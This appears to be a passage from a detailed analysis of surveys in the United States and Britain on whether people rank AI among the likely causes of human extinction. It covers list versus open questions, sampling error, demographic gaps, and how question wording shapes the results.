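AI ranked fifth out of five threats in the single-choice poll and fifth out of 11 in YouGov's August 2025 poll, behind the same four threats both times. Fewer people chose the other six threats on YouGov's list, which included zombies and aliens. AI's rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else was on the list.

How the pollster groups the threats also affects the ranking. In January 2022, just before showing the list, YouGov asked British respondents whether technology (such as AI or nuclear weapons) or an environmental cause (such as climate change or an asteroid) was more likely to end humanity. Environmental causes led by 51% to 27%, but nuclear war was then the most common choice from the list, because the list split environmental causes into climate change, asteroids, volcanoes and tsunamis, bees, and solar flares. Together these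 received 113 choices for every 100 respondents, compared with 50 for nuclear war and AI combined.

Combining or splitting options could also change AI's rank. If YouGov had combined the asteroid option and the volcano or tsunami option into "a natural disaster" in September 2025, AI would have come sixth instead of seventh. If it had listed robots and AI separately in August, some people would have chosen only one, and each might have ranked below a religious apocalypse.

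#### Do other threats crowd AI out?

Adding a threat to the list lowers AI's share only if some people who would have chosen AI choose the new threat instead. Political differences in the single-choice poll of April 2023 may reflect this competition between threats. Elsey and Moss estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats would choose AI. They suggested that some Republicans who did not choose climate change chose AI instead.

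When people can choose up to three threats, they often choose fewer. The August 2025 shares, including "other", add up to 208%. Because 10% of respondents said they did not know, the remaining 90% made about 2.3 choices each on average. If all of them chose at least one threat, between 28% and 59% of the whole sample used all three choices. Those who chose only one or two threats could have added AI without dropping another, so the three-choice limit does not explain why some of them left it out.

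After the invasion of Ukraine, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points, but no other threat lost much support. So most of the people who newly chose nuclear war must have added it to their other choices or moved from "don't know". When the share choosing AI rose by ten points in 2023, the share choosing nuclear war fell by six and climate change by three, so some people may have switched to AI from those threats. But the share choosing nuclear war could also have fallen because the shock of the invasion was fading. To distinguish these explanations, YouGov would have to ask the same people twice or show different lists to randomly chosen groups.

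#### Leaving AI out is not the same as dismissing it

In the British surveys, people also said, for each threat, whether the government should be developing realistic contingency plans. The share who wanted such plans for AI was much higher than the share who picked AI from the list.

| Year | Chose AI as a likely cause of extinction | Wanted a government plan for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 27% |
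| January 2022 | 7% | 43% |
| 2023 | 17% | 64% |

In 2023, at least 47% of Britons wanted a plan for AI but did not choose it from the list. AI had also risen in the ranking of threats that people wanted a plan for. In January 2022, support for a plan was 18 points lower for AI than for volcanoes and tsunamis. By 2023, support was 64% for both, and 62% for asteroids.

People can want a plan for a threat without expecting it to kill everyone. In January 2022, 72% wanted a plan for bees dying out, but only 16% considered that a likely cause of extinction. Support for a plan may also depend on whether people think the government could do anything useful. The 64% is therefore a poor measure of how many Britons expected AI to cause extinction, but it shows that many who left AI off their short list still took it seriously.

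## Which threats do people name when they are given no list?

An open question measures which threats come to mind, so few people may name a threat that most would call likely if asked about it.

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory asked 500 American and Dutch adults to name three possible causes of human extinction, showed them a news article or video about the dangers of AI, and then asked again. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that on average 40% of participants added AI to their answers or ranked it higher than before. There was no comparison group, and some participants probably guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Even so, answers to an open question clearly depend a great deal on what people have just read or watched.

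### The British survey of 2024

From July 31 to August 2, 2024, Elsey and Moss asked British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. On Prolific, 1,496 people began the survey. Elsey and Moss removed 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, four who failed an attention check and five who wrote nonsense or nothing, which left 1,452. The survey was meant to take two minutes, so most people probably wrote down the first causes they thought of.

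Elsey and Moss drew up 18 categories of threat, plus one for other answers and one for gibberish. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, assigned each distinct answer to a category and rated how well it fitted. The researchers then gave the model each answer again with the category's definition and asked whether the match was right. Finally, a person checked the results and corrected mistakes. The definitions settled many borderline cases. For example, "rising sea levels" counted as climate change but "drought" did not, and "disease" counted as a pandemic but "cancer" did not.

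Elsey and Moss weighted the results by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. The table gives their estimates for six of the categories.

| Threat | Share of British adults who would name it |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Cosmic events, such as asteroids and solar flares | 25% |
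| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

Climate change comes first when the categories are counted separately, but war comes first when related categories are combined. Answers such as "world war" that didn't mention nuclear weapons went into a category for war and mass violence, separate from weapons of mass destruction. When Elsey and Moss combined the two, the total was 75%, so at least 33% of people wrote about war in general. Many of them presumably had a nuclear war in mind. Climate change and other environmental problems together came to 65%.

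AI ranks no higher than seventh among the separate categories, or sixth if the related ones are combined. It is one point behind natural disasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance because its margin of error could be as wide as 2.2 points even before accounting for weighting. AI is 16 points behind cosmic events, which is far too much for chance to explain.

#### Competition for three spaces

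Many of YouGov's respondents did not use all their choices. In the open survey, 1,302 of the 1,452 people (90%) named three different threats, so most of them would have had to leave one out to name AI.

Reform UK voters tended to mention AI the most, possibly because they seldom named climate change and so had a space left for another threat. Elsey and Moss found a similar pattern among respondents who were neither white nor Asian. These respondents were less likely than white respondents to name climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and tended to name AI more. Elsey and Moss did not offer the same explanation for this group, but it would fit equally well. The estimates for small groups are uncertain, and other explanations are possible.

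Men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. They also seemed somewhat more likely to name AI, but the data are consistent with no difference. Older people named climate change less often. Starting from the overall figure of 58%, being 20 years older lowers the estimate by about seven points.

### Naming a threat and recognising it

Elsey and Moss compared their results with YouGov's 2023 British poll, in which 38% chose climate change and 17% chose AI from a list. In the open survey, 58% named climate change and 9% named AI. People named about three threats each in the open survey but chose only about two from YouGov's list, which explains part of the rise for climate change. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, so its fall by almost half suggests that being on a list helps AI more than it helps climate change.

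Elsey and Moss give two possible reasons, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody suggests it, but then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. Seeing AI on a pollster's list would then reassure them that it is an acceptable answer. A pollster could test the second explanation by telling half the respondents that experts take some unusual threats seriously, without saying which. If embarrassment were the main reason, more people in that half should name AI.

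In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory asked people in the United States to name three possible causes of human extinction, and 12% named AI. That is far below the 44% who rated AI as at least a somewhat likely cause in YouGov's poll that month, but above the 4% who would have chosen it as the single most likely cause.

The Existential Risk Observatory describes people who name AI as "aware" of the risk and everyone else as "unaware". These labels are misleading because a person can know the arguments about AI and still think that three other threats are more likely. A reader made this objection to the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which reports the December 2025 result. The post's author accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference, because people rarely have three other serious concerns about extinction. The British survey suggests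 otherwise, since nine in ten respondents named three different threats, and war, climate change and pandemics were all common answers.

Naming AI also doesn't mean that someone expects it to cause extinction. Both organisations asked for three causes, so a person who thinks extinction is practically impossible still has three spaces to fill. The same reader pointed out that two people can put AI in their top three while disagreeing enormously about how likely it is to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss list this among the limitations of their survey.

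### The American series since 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans five times, in an open question, to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Answers that mention AI, robots or computers count towards AI's share, but "technology" does not. All participants were adults living in the United States and fluent in English, recruited through Prolific.

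| Date | Named AI | Margin of error | Change since previous survey | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.6 points | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.4 points | +5 points | ±4.3 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points | +3 points | ±5.3 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points | +9 points | ±6.3 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 points | +10 points | ±7.2 points |

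The post that reports the 34% is undated, but it was online by August 19, 2026. It gives 34% as the figure "today" and mentions "the rogue AI summer", so people probably answered in July or August.

The Existential Risk Observatory gives a sample size of 300, but the first two samples appear to have been slightly larger. Its *AI X-risk in the News* reports 350 participants in April 2023 and gives the first two results more precisely, as 6.9% and 12.3%, which match 24 and 43 people out of 350 naming AI. In December 2022, seven of the ten groups of 50 saw English-language articles or videos and three saw Dutch ones, which also suggests about 350 Americans. The margins in the table therefore assume 350 people in the first two surveys and 300 in the others.

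The Observatory ran the first two surveys mainly to study the effect of news stories, but the figures in the table come from answers people gave before seeing any. *AI X-risk in the News* describes the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%. The correct figure is 78%, since the second share is 1.78 times the first.

#### What samples of 300 can show

When two polls ask different people the same question, the margin of error for the change between them is

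1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. For the rise from 24% to 34%, this gives

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) = 0.072

or 7.2 points. The rise of ten points is larger than that, so it probably isn't just chance, but the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The increase between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be chance. Over the whole series the share rose by 27 points, with a margin of only six, so people recruited in this way have almost certainly become more likely to name AI.

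The author also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. The share of people who named AI rose by nine points in the 20 months to December 2025, or 5.4 points a year, and then by ten points in about eight months, or 15 points a year. The difference is 9.6 points a year, but its margin of error is about 13 points a year, partly because both rates depend on the December 2025 survey. If that survey happened to find too few people who named AI, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. A steady increase would fit the figures nearly as well, and the author acknowledges that there are too few surveys to be sure.

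The Observatory calls its method "rough" and says that some participants did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves. For that reason, the author does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Careless answers matter less for the trend if they were about as common in every survey.

If more participants have started using chatbots to fill in surveys, AI's share of answers could rise without any change in opinion, because a chatbot asked for three likely causes of extinction would probably mention AI. AI-written answers appeared to be rare in Pew's data from late 2024, but that was well before the latest survey.

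#### Do the participants represent the American public?

The makeup of the sample is a larger problem than sampling error. Prolific is an opt-in panel, and the Observatory reports no weighting. Commenting on the 2022 study, Rethink Priorities co-founder Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated. By his figures, 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

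This could exaggerate the trend as well as the level. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but has hardly changed among conservatives (45% then and 44% now). In a sample of 74% liberals and 26% conservatives, concern would have risen by about 14 points, compared with nine points in a sample split equally. This illustration is crude because it ignores moderates and uses a question about concern, but it shows that an unweighted sample could make a national rise look about 50% larger than it was.

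Other polls also suggest that the Observatory's figures are too high for the whole country. In August 2025, 16% of Americans chose AI from a YouGov list. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named it without a list. This is surprising because people in Britain had named AI much less often than they chose it from a list. Public opinion may have changed in those four months, and the Observatory's participants had to give three answers while many of YouGov's respondents gave fewer. But the Observatory's more liberal and educated sample probably explains some of the gap.

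The two organisations' British results show a similar gap. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, says on its *Polls and surveys* page that the Observatory found 19% awareness in Britain and the Netherlands and 15% in the United States. Rethink Priorities estimated 9% for Britain in 2024. Both organisations recruited people through Prolific, so the difference may come from the weighting or from how they sorted the answers.

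The Existential Risk Observatory also has a stake in the result because it is a campaigning group. Its *Results and 2022 targets* (2022) lists a target of at least three articles in leading American media, and a rise in awareness would suggest that this kind of work is succeeding. But its simple rule for counting answers leaves little room for judgment, and the group invites readers interested in the data to get in touch.

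The sample probably overstates the share of Americans who would name AI without a list, but even an accurate share would understate how many people take the threat seriously when asked about it. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned, more than twice the share who had named AI in the Observatory's survey that summer.

### Has AI moved up the ranking?

The Observatory's posts report how many people named AI but give no figures for any other threat. They show that AI comes to mind more often than it used to, but not which threats it has overtaken.

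The British survey gives a rough idea of how much the increase would change AI's rank if Americans named the other threats as often as Britons did in 2024. With general war grouped with nuclear weapons and pollution grouped with climate change, an AI share of 7% would rank sixth at best, behind war, the environment, pandemics, cosmic events and natural disasters. A share of 34% would rank fourth, just behind pandemics at 37%. AI would rise only two places or a few more, even though its share grew about fivefold, because the most common answers started so far ahead.

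However, the other shares have probably changed. If most people were already filling all three spaces in 2022, nearly everyone who has since added AI must have dropped something else. AI could have passed pandemics if people dropped those as memories of the coronavirus faded, but it would still be behind if they mostly dropped rarer answers, such as overpopulation. AI has entered the top ten of Chapman University's list of American fears, which makes some rise in the ranking more plausible, although that survey was not about extinction.

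The Observatory could find AI's rank among its participants' answers in all five surveys by counting the other answers in the same way, without running another survey. Because it asked each participant for three causes in order of probability, the counts would also show how many people put AI first and how many put it third.

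## Why does AI usually land in the middle?

AI ranked fifth overall in YouGov's August 2025 poll, but its rank varied considerably between groups. Adults under 30 put it third, and those aged 65 or over put it seventh. No group that YouGov reported put AI first or second, and at least three-quarters of the people in every group did not choose it. Differences between groups therefore explain only part of AI's middling rank, and the rest depends on why most people in every group chose something else.

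### Age

YouGov let respondents pick up to three threats. The table shows the share of each group that picked each of the eight most popular ones.

| Threat | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 61% | 54% | 50% | 56% | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 49% | 40% | 25% | 26% | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| Pandemic | 20% | 29% | 24% | 31% | 35% | 24% | 19% |
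| Asteroid | 13% | 23% | 25% | 24% | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| AI | 21% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 13% | 15% | 14% | 19% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| Religious apocalypse | 9% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 11% | 19% |
| The bees dying out | 8% | 8% | 14% | 15% | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| AI's rank | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| People interviewed | 293 | 268 | 351 | 216 | 406 | 436 | 286 |

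These subsamples are small. If weights vary as much within each group as in the whole sample, the margin of error for AI's 21% among adults under 30 is about six points. AI's one-point lead over a pandemic in that group is therefore too small to show that it ranks higher. Even its eight-point lead over an asteroid could be chance, because the margin of error for that gap could be as large as 8.7 points. AI's true rank in this group could be as low as sixth.

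The evidence that AI's share falls with age is stronger. The share drops with each older age group, and the gap between the youngest and oldest is ten points, with a margin of error of 8.2. Leaving out people who said "don't know", both of these groups made about 2.3 choices on average, so younger people ticking more boxes doesn't explain the gap.

This helps to interpret YouGov's ratings from April 2023, in which young adults were more concerned than older ones about AI but also about most other threats. YouGov also found that 30% of young adults thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of the oldest group. General pessimism like this can raise every figure in a set of ratings, but not when people have only three choices, so some of the age difference must be specific to AI.

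Joke answers could explain part of the age gap on AI. In August 2025, 6% of the youngest adults and almost none of the oldest chose a zombie apocalypse. If a similar share of the youngest chose "robots / artificial intelligence" as a joke, excluding them would shrink the gap from ten points to about four. But 2% of both groups chose aliens, so there is no sign that young respondents favored absurd answers in general.

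AI's rank also depends on how often each age group chooses the other threats. Among people under 30, 21% chose AI, which put it third. The same share would put it only fifth among people aged 65 or over, who chose pandemics, climate change and asteroids at higher rates than 21%.

### Party

Republicans chose AI more often than climate change (18% compared with 12%), while Democrats chose climate change more than four times as often as AI (56% compared with 12%). The Democratic gap is far too large to be chance, but the Republican gap could be, because its margin of error could be as wide as 8.3 points. The six-point difference between the parties on AI could also be chance, since its margin of error is about seven points.

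Climate change is the threat that divides the parties, by 44 points. Republicans rank it eighth, but they still rank AI no higher than fifth. They place asteroids and a religious apocalypse above AI instead.

Democrats may also have had fewer picks left for AI. Those who made any choice picked about 2.5 threats each, compared with 2.2 for Republicans, and many had already used two picks on nuclear war and climate change. Rating questions don't limit how many threats people can express concern about, and in those the political difference disappears or reverses. In YouGov's 2023 ratings, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, but liberals have since become much more concerned than conservatives. In a separate YouGov survey about technology, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, although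 some may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Reform UK voters, who tended to name AI the most in the 2024 British survey, probably did not take the idea from their party. Elsey and Moss note that the party's manifesto did not raise concerns about AI. They proposed asking voters to rate each threat, to see whether Reform voters really think AI is more dangerous or name it only to fill a space in their answers. Nobody appears to have done this in Britain. The American ratings are the nearest substitute, and they support the second explanation, because conservatives were hardly more concerned than liberals even in 2023.

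Growing concern among liberals could also have changed the answers to the pick-list question since August 2025. Democrats may now choose AI at least as often as Republicans do.

### Sex, race, education and region

Men and women chose AI about equally often in August 2025 (16% and 17%), but women were less likely to choose an asteroid, so AI tied for fourth among them. AI also came fourth among Black respondents, with 17%, again mainly because few chose an asteroid, but YouGov interviewed only 145 of them. In Britain, education made no clear difference to whether people named AI, although more educated people named nuclear weapons more often.

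The widest gap on AI was between regions. A quarter of people in the Northeast chose it, compared with 11% in the West. This 14-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about nine points, but nothing in the poll explains it. YouGov divided the sample by sex, age, race, party, vote, income and region, and with so many comparisons, a few large gaps will appear by chance. The age difference is more credible because other polls have found it too.

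None of these characteristics predicts very well who worries about AI. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and online reasoning tools, studied 16 concerns about AI among people in the United States in October 2025. Demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern, and political alignment had no statistically significant effect. The study covered concerns such as inequality and discrimination, so worry about extinction could follow a different pattern. But even in the YouGov poll, most of the variation was within groups. For example, 79% of the youngest adults did not choose AI.

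### Reasons people give for ranking AI below other threats

The most direct evidence on people's reasons comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in 2023. The statement, released by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that year, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

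For the follow-up, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific who had not taken its previous AI surveys. Participants said whether they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the coding. A comment could count towards several themes, but only if the participant expressed them explicitly. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

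| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The statement probably inflated the top figure by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, since many people replied that AI was not as bad as those. But others brought up climate change, which the statement had not mentioned, so its wording was not the only reason people compared AI with other threats.

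The sample was unweighted, and the percentages describe a minority of respondents, so the 36% who mentioned other priorities are about 11% of everyone surveyed. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones afterwards. Someone might therefore still disagree after their stated objection was answered.

These comments are also of limited use in explaining why people leave AI off a list of likely causes of extinction, because most of those people would probably agree with the statement. If 59% still agreed in August 2025, when 16% chose AI, then at least 43% of Americans agreed that the risk should be a global priority but did not choose AI as one of the most likely causes. Nobody has coded their reasons. Rethink Priorities read the comments of those who agreed but did not analyse them formally, because many just repeated that AI was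 a risk.

### Do people think extinction from AI is impossible?

Some people think AI could not cause human extinction, but they are too few to explain AI's rank. One in ten called it impossible in YouGov's April 2023 poll, and 13% gave it a probability of exactly zero in Rethink Priorities' survey that June. If everyone who answered "impossible" in the YouGov poll had answered "likely" instead, the "likely" share for AI would have reached 54%, and AI would have risen from seventh place to fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, an act of God and a pandemic.

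A larger group may consider extinction from AI possible but far-fetched. The coded comments give some idea of why. Several people argued that AI only does what humans program it to do, or that somebody could switch it off. Others thought that a machine without consciousness or emotions would have no reason to take over. Few dismissed the idea as science fiction, although some may have avoided that objection because they wanted to sound reasonable.

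People can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still worry seriously about it. Some who rejected the idea still wanted careful monitoring, and one thought governments' use of AI on their own people was the greater danger. If pollsters asked about a catastrophe that left survivors, AI might therefore rank higher, although other threats would presumably gain as well.

### Do other dangers seem more urgent?

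Respondents often discussed urgency in their comments. Of those who disagreed with the statement, 7.9% said both that other priorities mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat, which was the most common combination of themes. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people saw AI's present limitations as a sufficient reason not to worry now. One respondent, for example, could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. People who reasoned this way may have assumed that progress would be slow or that there would be time to respond.

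Among people who disagreed, those in the younger half (the median age was 30) were more likely to mention other priorities, at 43.3% compared with 27.8% of the older half. The older half were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction, at 28.4% compared with 19.1%. Rethink Priorities looked for such differences but had not predicted them in advance, so both need confirming. The first fits the YouGov poll, in which about half of the youngest adults chose climate change.

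A respondent who has a few seconds to choose may well pick what seems pressing today. Urgency should not affect the answer, though, because YouGov asks what is most likely to cause extinction and sets no deadline.

Preventing extinction of any kind faces the same competition. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 62.7% agreed. They asked another 251 to rank eight issues by importance. Reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transportation and car crashes ranked lower. Rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, so a fair number of people must have placed it near the top or near the bottom.

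Something similar happens with AI. Many people call it a serious threat when asked about it directly but leave it out when they have to choose among threats. The parallel is loose because Coleman and colleagues compared extinction with everyday problems and did not ask people to rank AI against other causes of extinction.

Their experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people set priorities by estimating probabilities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half, presumably because thinking about the city made it clear how much worse the death of everyone would be. By their own standards, more people in the first group should have put extinction first. But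 when participants chose between preventing extinction and five everyday issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups' averages were similar (0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it).

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but in another of their studies, the group that received no special instruction averaged −0.68 on what appears to be the same scale, favouring everyday issues. The two samples came from the same platform two months apart, so the questions asked beforehand may have affected priorities after all. Either way, a person who says that AI matters less than climate change has not necessarily compared how likely each is to kill everyone.

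### Are people choosing what they know?

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 paper on moral judgments about extinction, cites the argument that this leads people to neglect new kinds of risk. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and pandemics have killed millions, but AI has not caused a comparable disaster.

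Changes over time are the best evidence for this explanation. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) linked the jump in the share of Britons picking AI from a list to ChatGPT and to headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement. The share of Americans who name AI without being given a list has also grown since 2022. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's latest post, faster progress in AI and news about rogue AI may have caused the most recent increase.

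Urgency could also explain the rise. People who had thought AI was "not a threat yet" could have changed their minds as AI improved, whether or not they had heard more about extinction. To separate these explanations, pollsters would need to ask repeatedly when people expect AI to become dangerous, alongside the list of threats.

Personal experience seems to matter less than news. In 2025, 56% of Americans aged 65 or over chose nuclear war, compared with 61% of those under 30, even though the older group were adults during the last decade of the Cold War and the younger group were born after it. The coronavirus also did little to raise the share of Britons choosing a pandemic. Asteroids rank above AI in most of these polls, although nobody alive has seen one cause a global disaster. Films and school lessons about the dinosaurs may have made asteroids familiar, but films about robots should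 then have raised AI's rank too.

Evidence on how knowledge of AI relates to concern about it is mixed. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that 36% of 1,110 American adults surveyed in November and December 2024 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned than non-users.

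Age could explain both results. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 told YouGov that they understood what AI is "a great deal", compared with 5% of those 65 or over. Comparing men with women is a better test, because age should matter less. Men were more likely to say they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount (68% compared with 44%), but they were no more likely to choose it as a cause of extinction. Democrats also claimed more understanding than Republicans and chose AI less often. People rated their own understanding, and men may just be more confident, so the comparison weakens the case for a link between knowledge and fear but doesn't rule one out.

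### Is AI hidden inside other threats?

AI could contribute to extinction by helping to start a nuclear war or by making it easier to design a deadly virus. A respondent thinking of either possibility might choose "nuclear war" or "a pandemic" without also choosing AI. AI's share would then understate how dangerous people think it is.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. A few people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement described AI as a tool that humans could use for harm, which suggests they would blame the humans. In August 2025, 36% of Americans told YouGov that AI's effect on international peace and security had so far been negative, while 14% said it had been positive. Some of the 36% may think AI makes nuclear war more likely, but others may have meant disinformation or cyberattacks.

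Even a small overlap could matter. If one in ten of those who chose nuclear war expected AI to help start it, they would make up 5.5% of the sample, about a third as many people as chose AI. A follow-up question about how people thought the war or pandemic would begin could show whether such an overlap exists.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

Some people believe God will ultimately cause the end of the world. In August 2025, 19% of Republicans chose a religious apocalypse and 18% chose AI, while only 5% of Democrats chose a religious apocalypse. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse...* (2026), the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied how such beliefs affect people's responses to other dangers. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then surveyed 1,409 Americans.

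The participants were Catholics, Mainline Protestants, Evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third believed the world would end within their lifetime, far more than the 9–11% of Britons who told YouGov that an extinction event was likely in theirs. But the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. Billet told DW that by "the end of the world" some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the Earth. Some expect a utopia afterwards, at least for the righteous. So not everyone who expects the world to end expects humans to go extinct.

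The questionnaire measures how soon people expect the end of the world, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think a divine or supernatural force will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that each participant then answered questions about one randomly assigned category of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They said how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law.

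People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, considered the risks more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures. People who thought the end would be a good thing were more willing to support them, which the researchers could not explain. The patterns remained after the researchers allowed for political conservatism, neuroticism and religious fundamentalism. But this was a survey, so it cannot show that these beliefs cause the attitudes.

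Believing in a divine end does not seem to stop people from also blaming humans. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a study summary from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, reports that religious and non-religious people agreed that humans play an important role in the fate of the species. A believer could therefore choose both a religious apocalypse and AI from YouGov's list. The study cannot show where such people would rank AI, because each participant considered only one category of risk, and the technological category combined AI with disinformation.

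StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that younger participants held stronger beliefs about the end of the world in most of the religious groups, but not among Evangelicals or Muslims. This fits YouGov's 2023 finding that young adults were more concerned about extinction in general.

A larger project may eventually test several of these explanations together. The Oregon Research Institute (ORI) is studying public views of human extinction and the catastrophes that could cause it, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. ORI's *The End of the World* describes nationally representative surveys, experiments and focus groups to examine how people's perceptions of each threat relate to their emotions, culture and willingness to act. The National Science Foundation is funding the work from May 2025 to April 2028, and the project's page lists no findings yet.

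## How many say AI could destroy humanity when no other threat is mentioned?

News articles regularly report that most people think AI could wipe out humanity. One example is Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (September 2026). A year earlier, only 12% of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction, and it came seventh.

Both results can be right, because people answering a question about AI alone aren't asked to compare it with other threats. Many who say yes about AI would presumably say yes about nuclear war too. In YouGov's ratings of April 2023, 53% of Americans called climate change at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but it ranked fifth among the threats. Likewise, AI could rank first, fifth or lower even if a majority said it could destroy humanity.

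Surveys that focus on another threat can also find a majority who think it could destroy humanity. A contributor to *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of YouGov's 2023 poll, mentioned a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity. The contributor added that support for green parties in Europe had not surged as a result.

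Leaving out other threats does not seem to explain the high AI-only figures. YouGov ran two polls in April 2023, and only the second asked about other threats. Both found 46% concerned about AI, though the polls also differed in several other ways. The figures above 60% all come from questions worded differently.

### The main AI-only polls

The table covers the United States except where it says otherwise. Three of its results come from press reports: Reuters/Ipsos from The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, Yahoo/YouGov from Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, and Politico from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The others come from the pollsters themselves, including YouGov (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

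| Date | Pollster and sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% believed this |
| June 27–30, 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 adults | Same as April 2023 | 43% concerned (16% very, 27% somewhat) |
| October 23–27, 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
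| December 2025 | YouGov, about 1,200 UK adults | Concern that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 75% concerned (29% very, 45% somewhat) |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | YouGov, 1,099 adults | Same as April 2023 | 45% concerned (18% very, 27% somewhat) |
| September 13–15, 2026 | Politico/Public First, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
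| Published September 18, 2026 | CBS News | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | "Most" worried |
| Published September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University, adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |

In the wording column, phrases in quotation marks are question text. The other entries follow a description by the pollster or a news report, so the questionnaire's wording may differ slightly.

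CBS News's question is the least relevant to extinction, because an AI system that injured one person would have harmed people.

### How the wording changes the result

The results tend to be higher when the claim is weaker. In its American polls, YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, and the three results in the table are between 43% and 46%. Politico asked about the risk that AI *could* destroy humanity, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Asked whether AI could *threaten* humanity or human survival, about three-quarters of respondents in both Britain and the United States were concerned.

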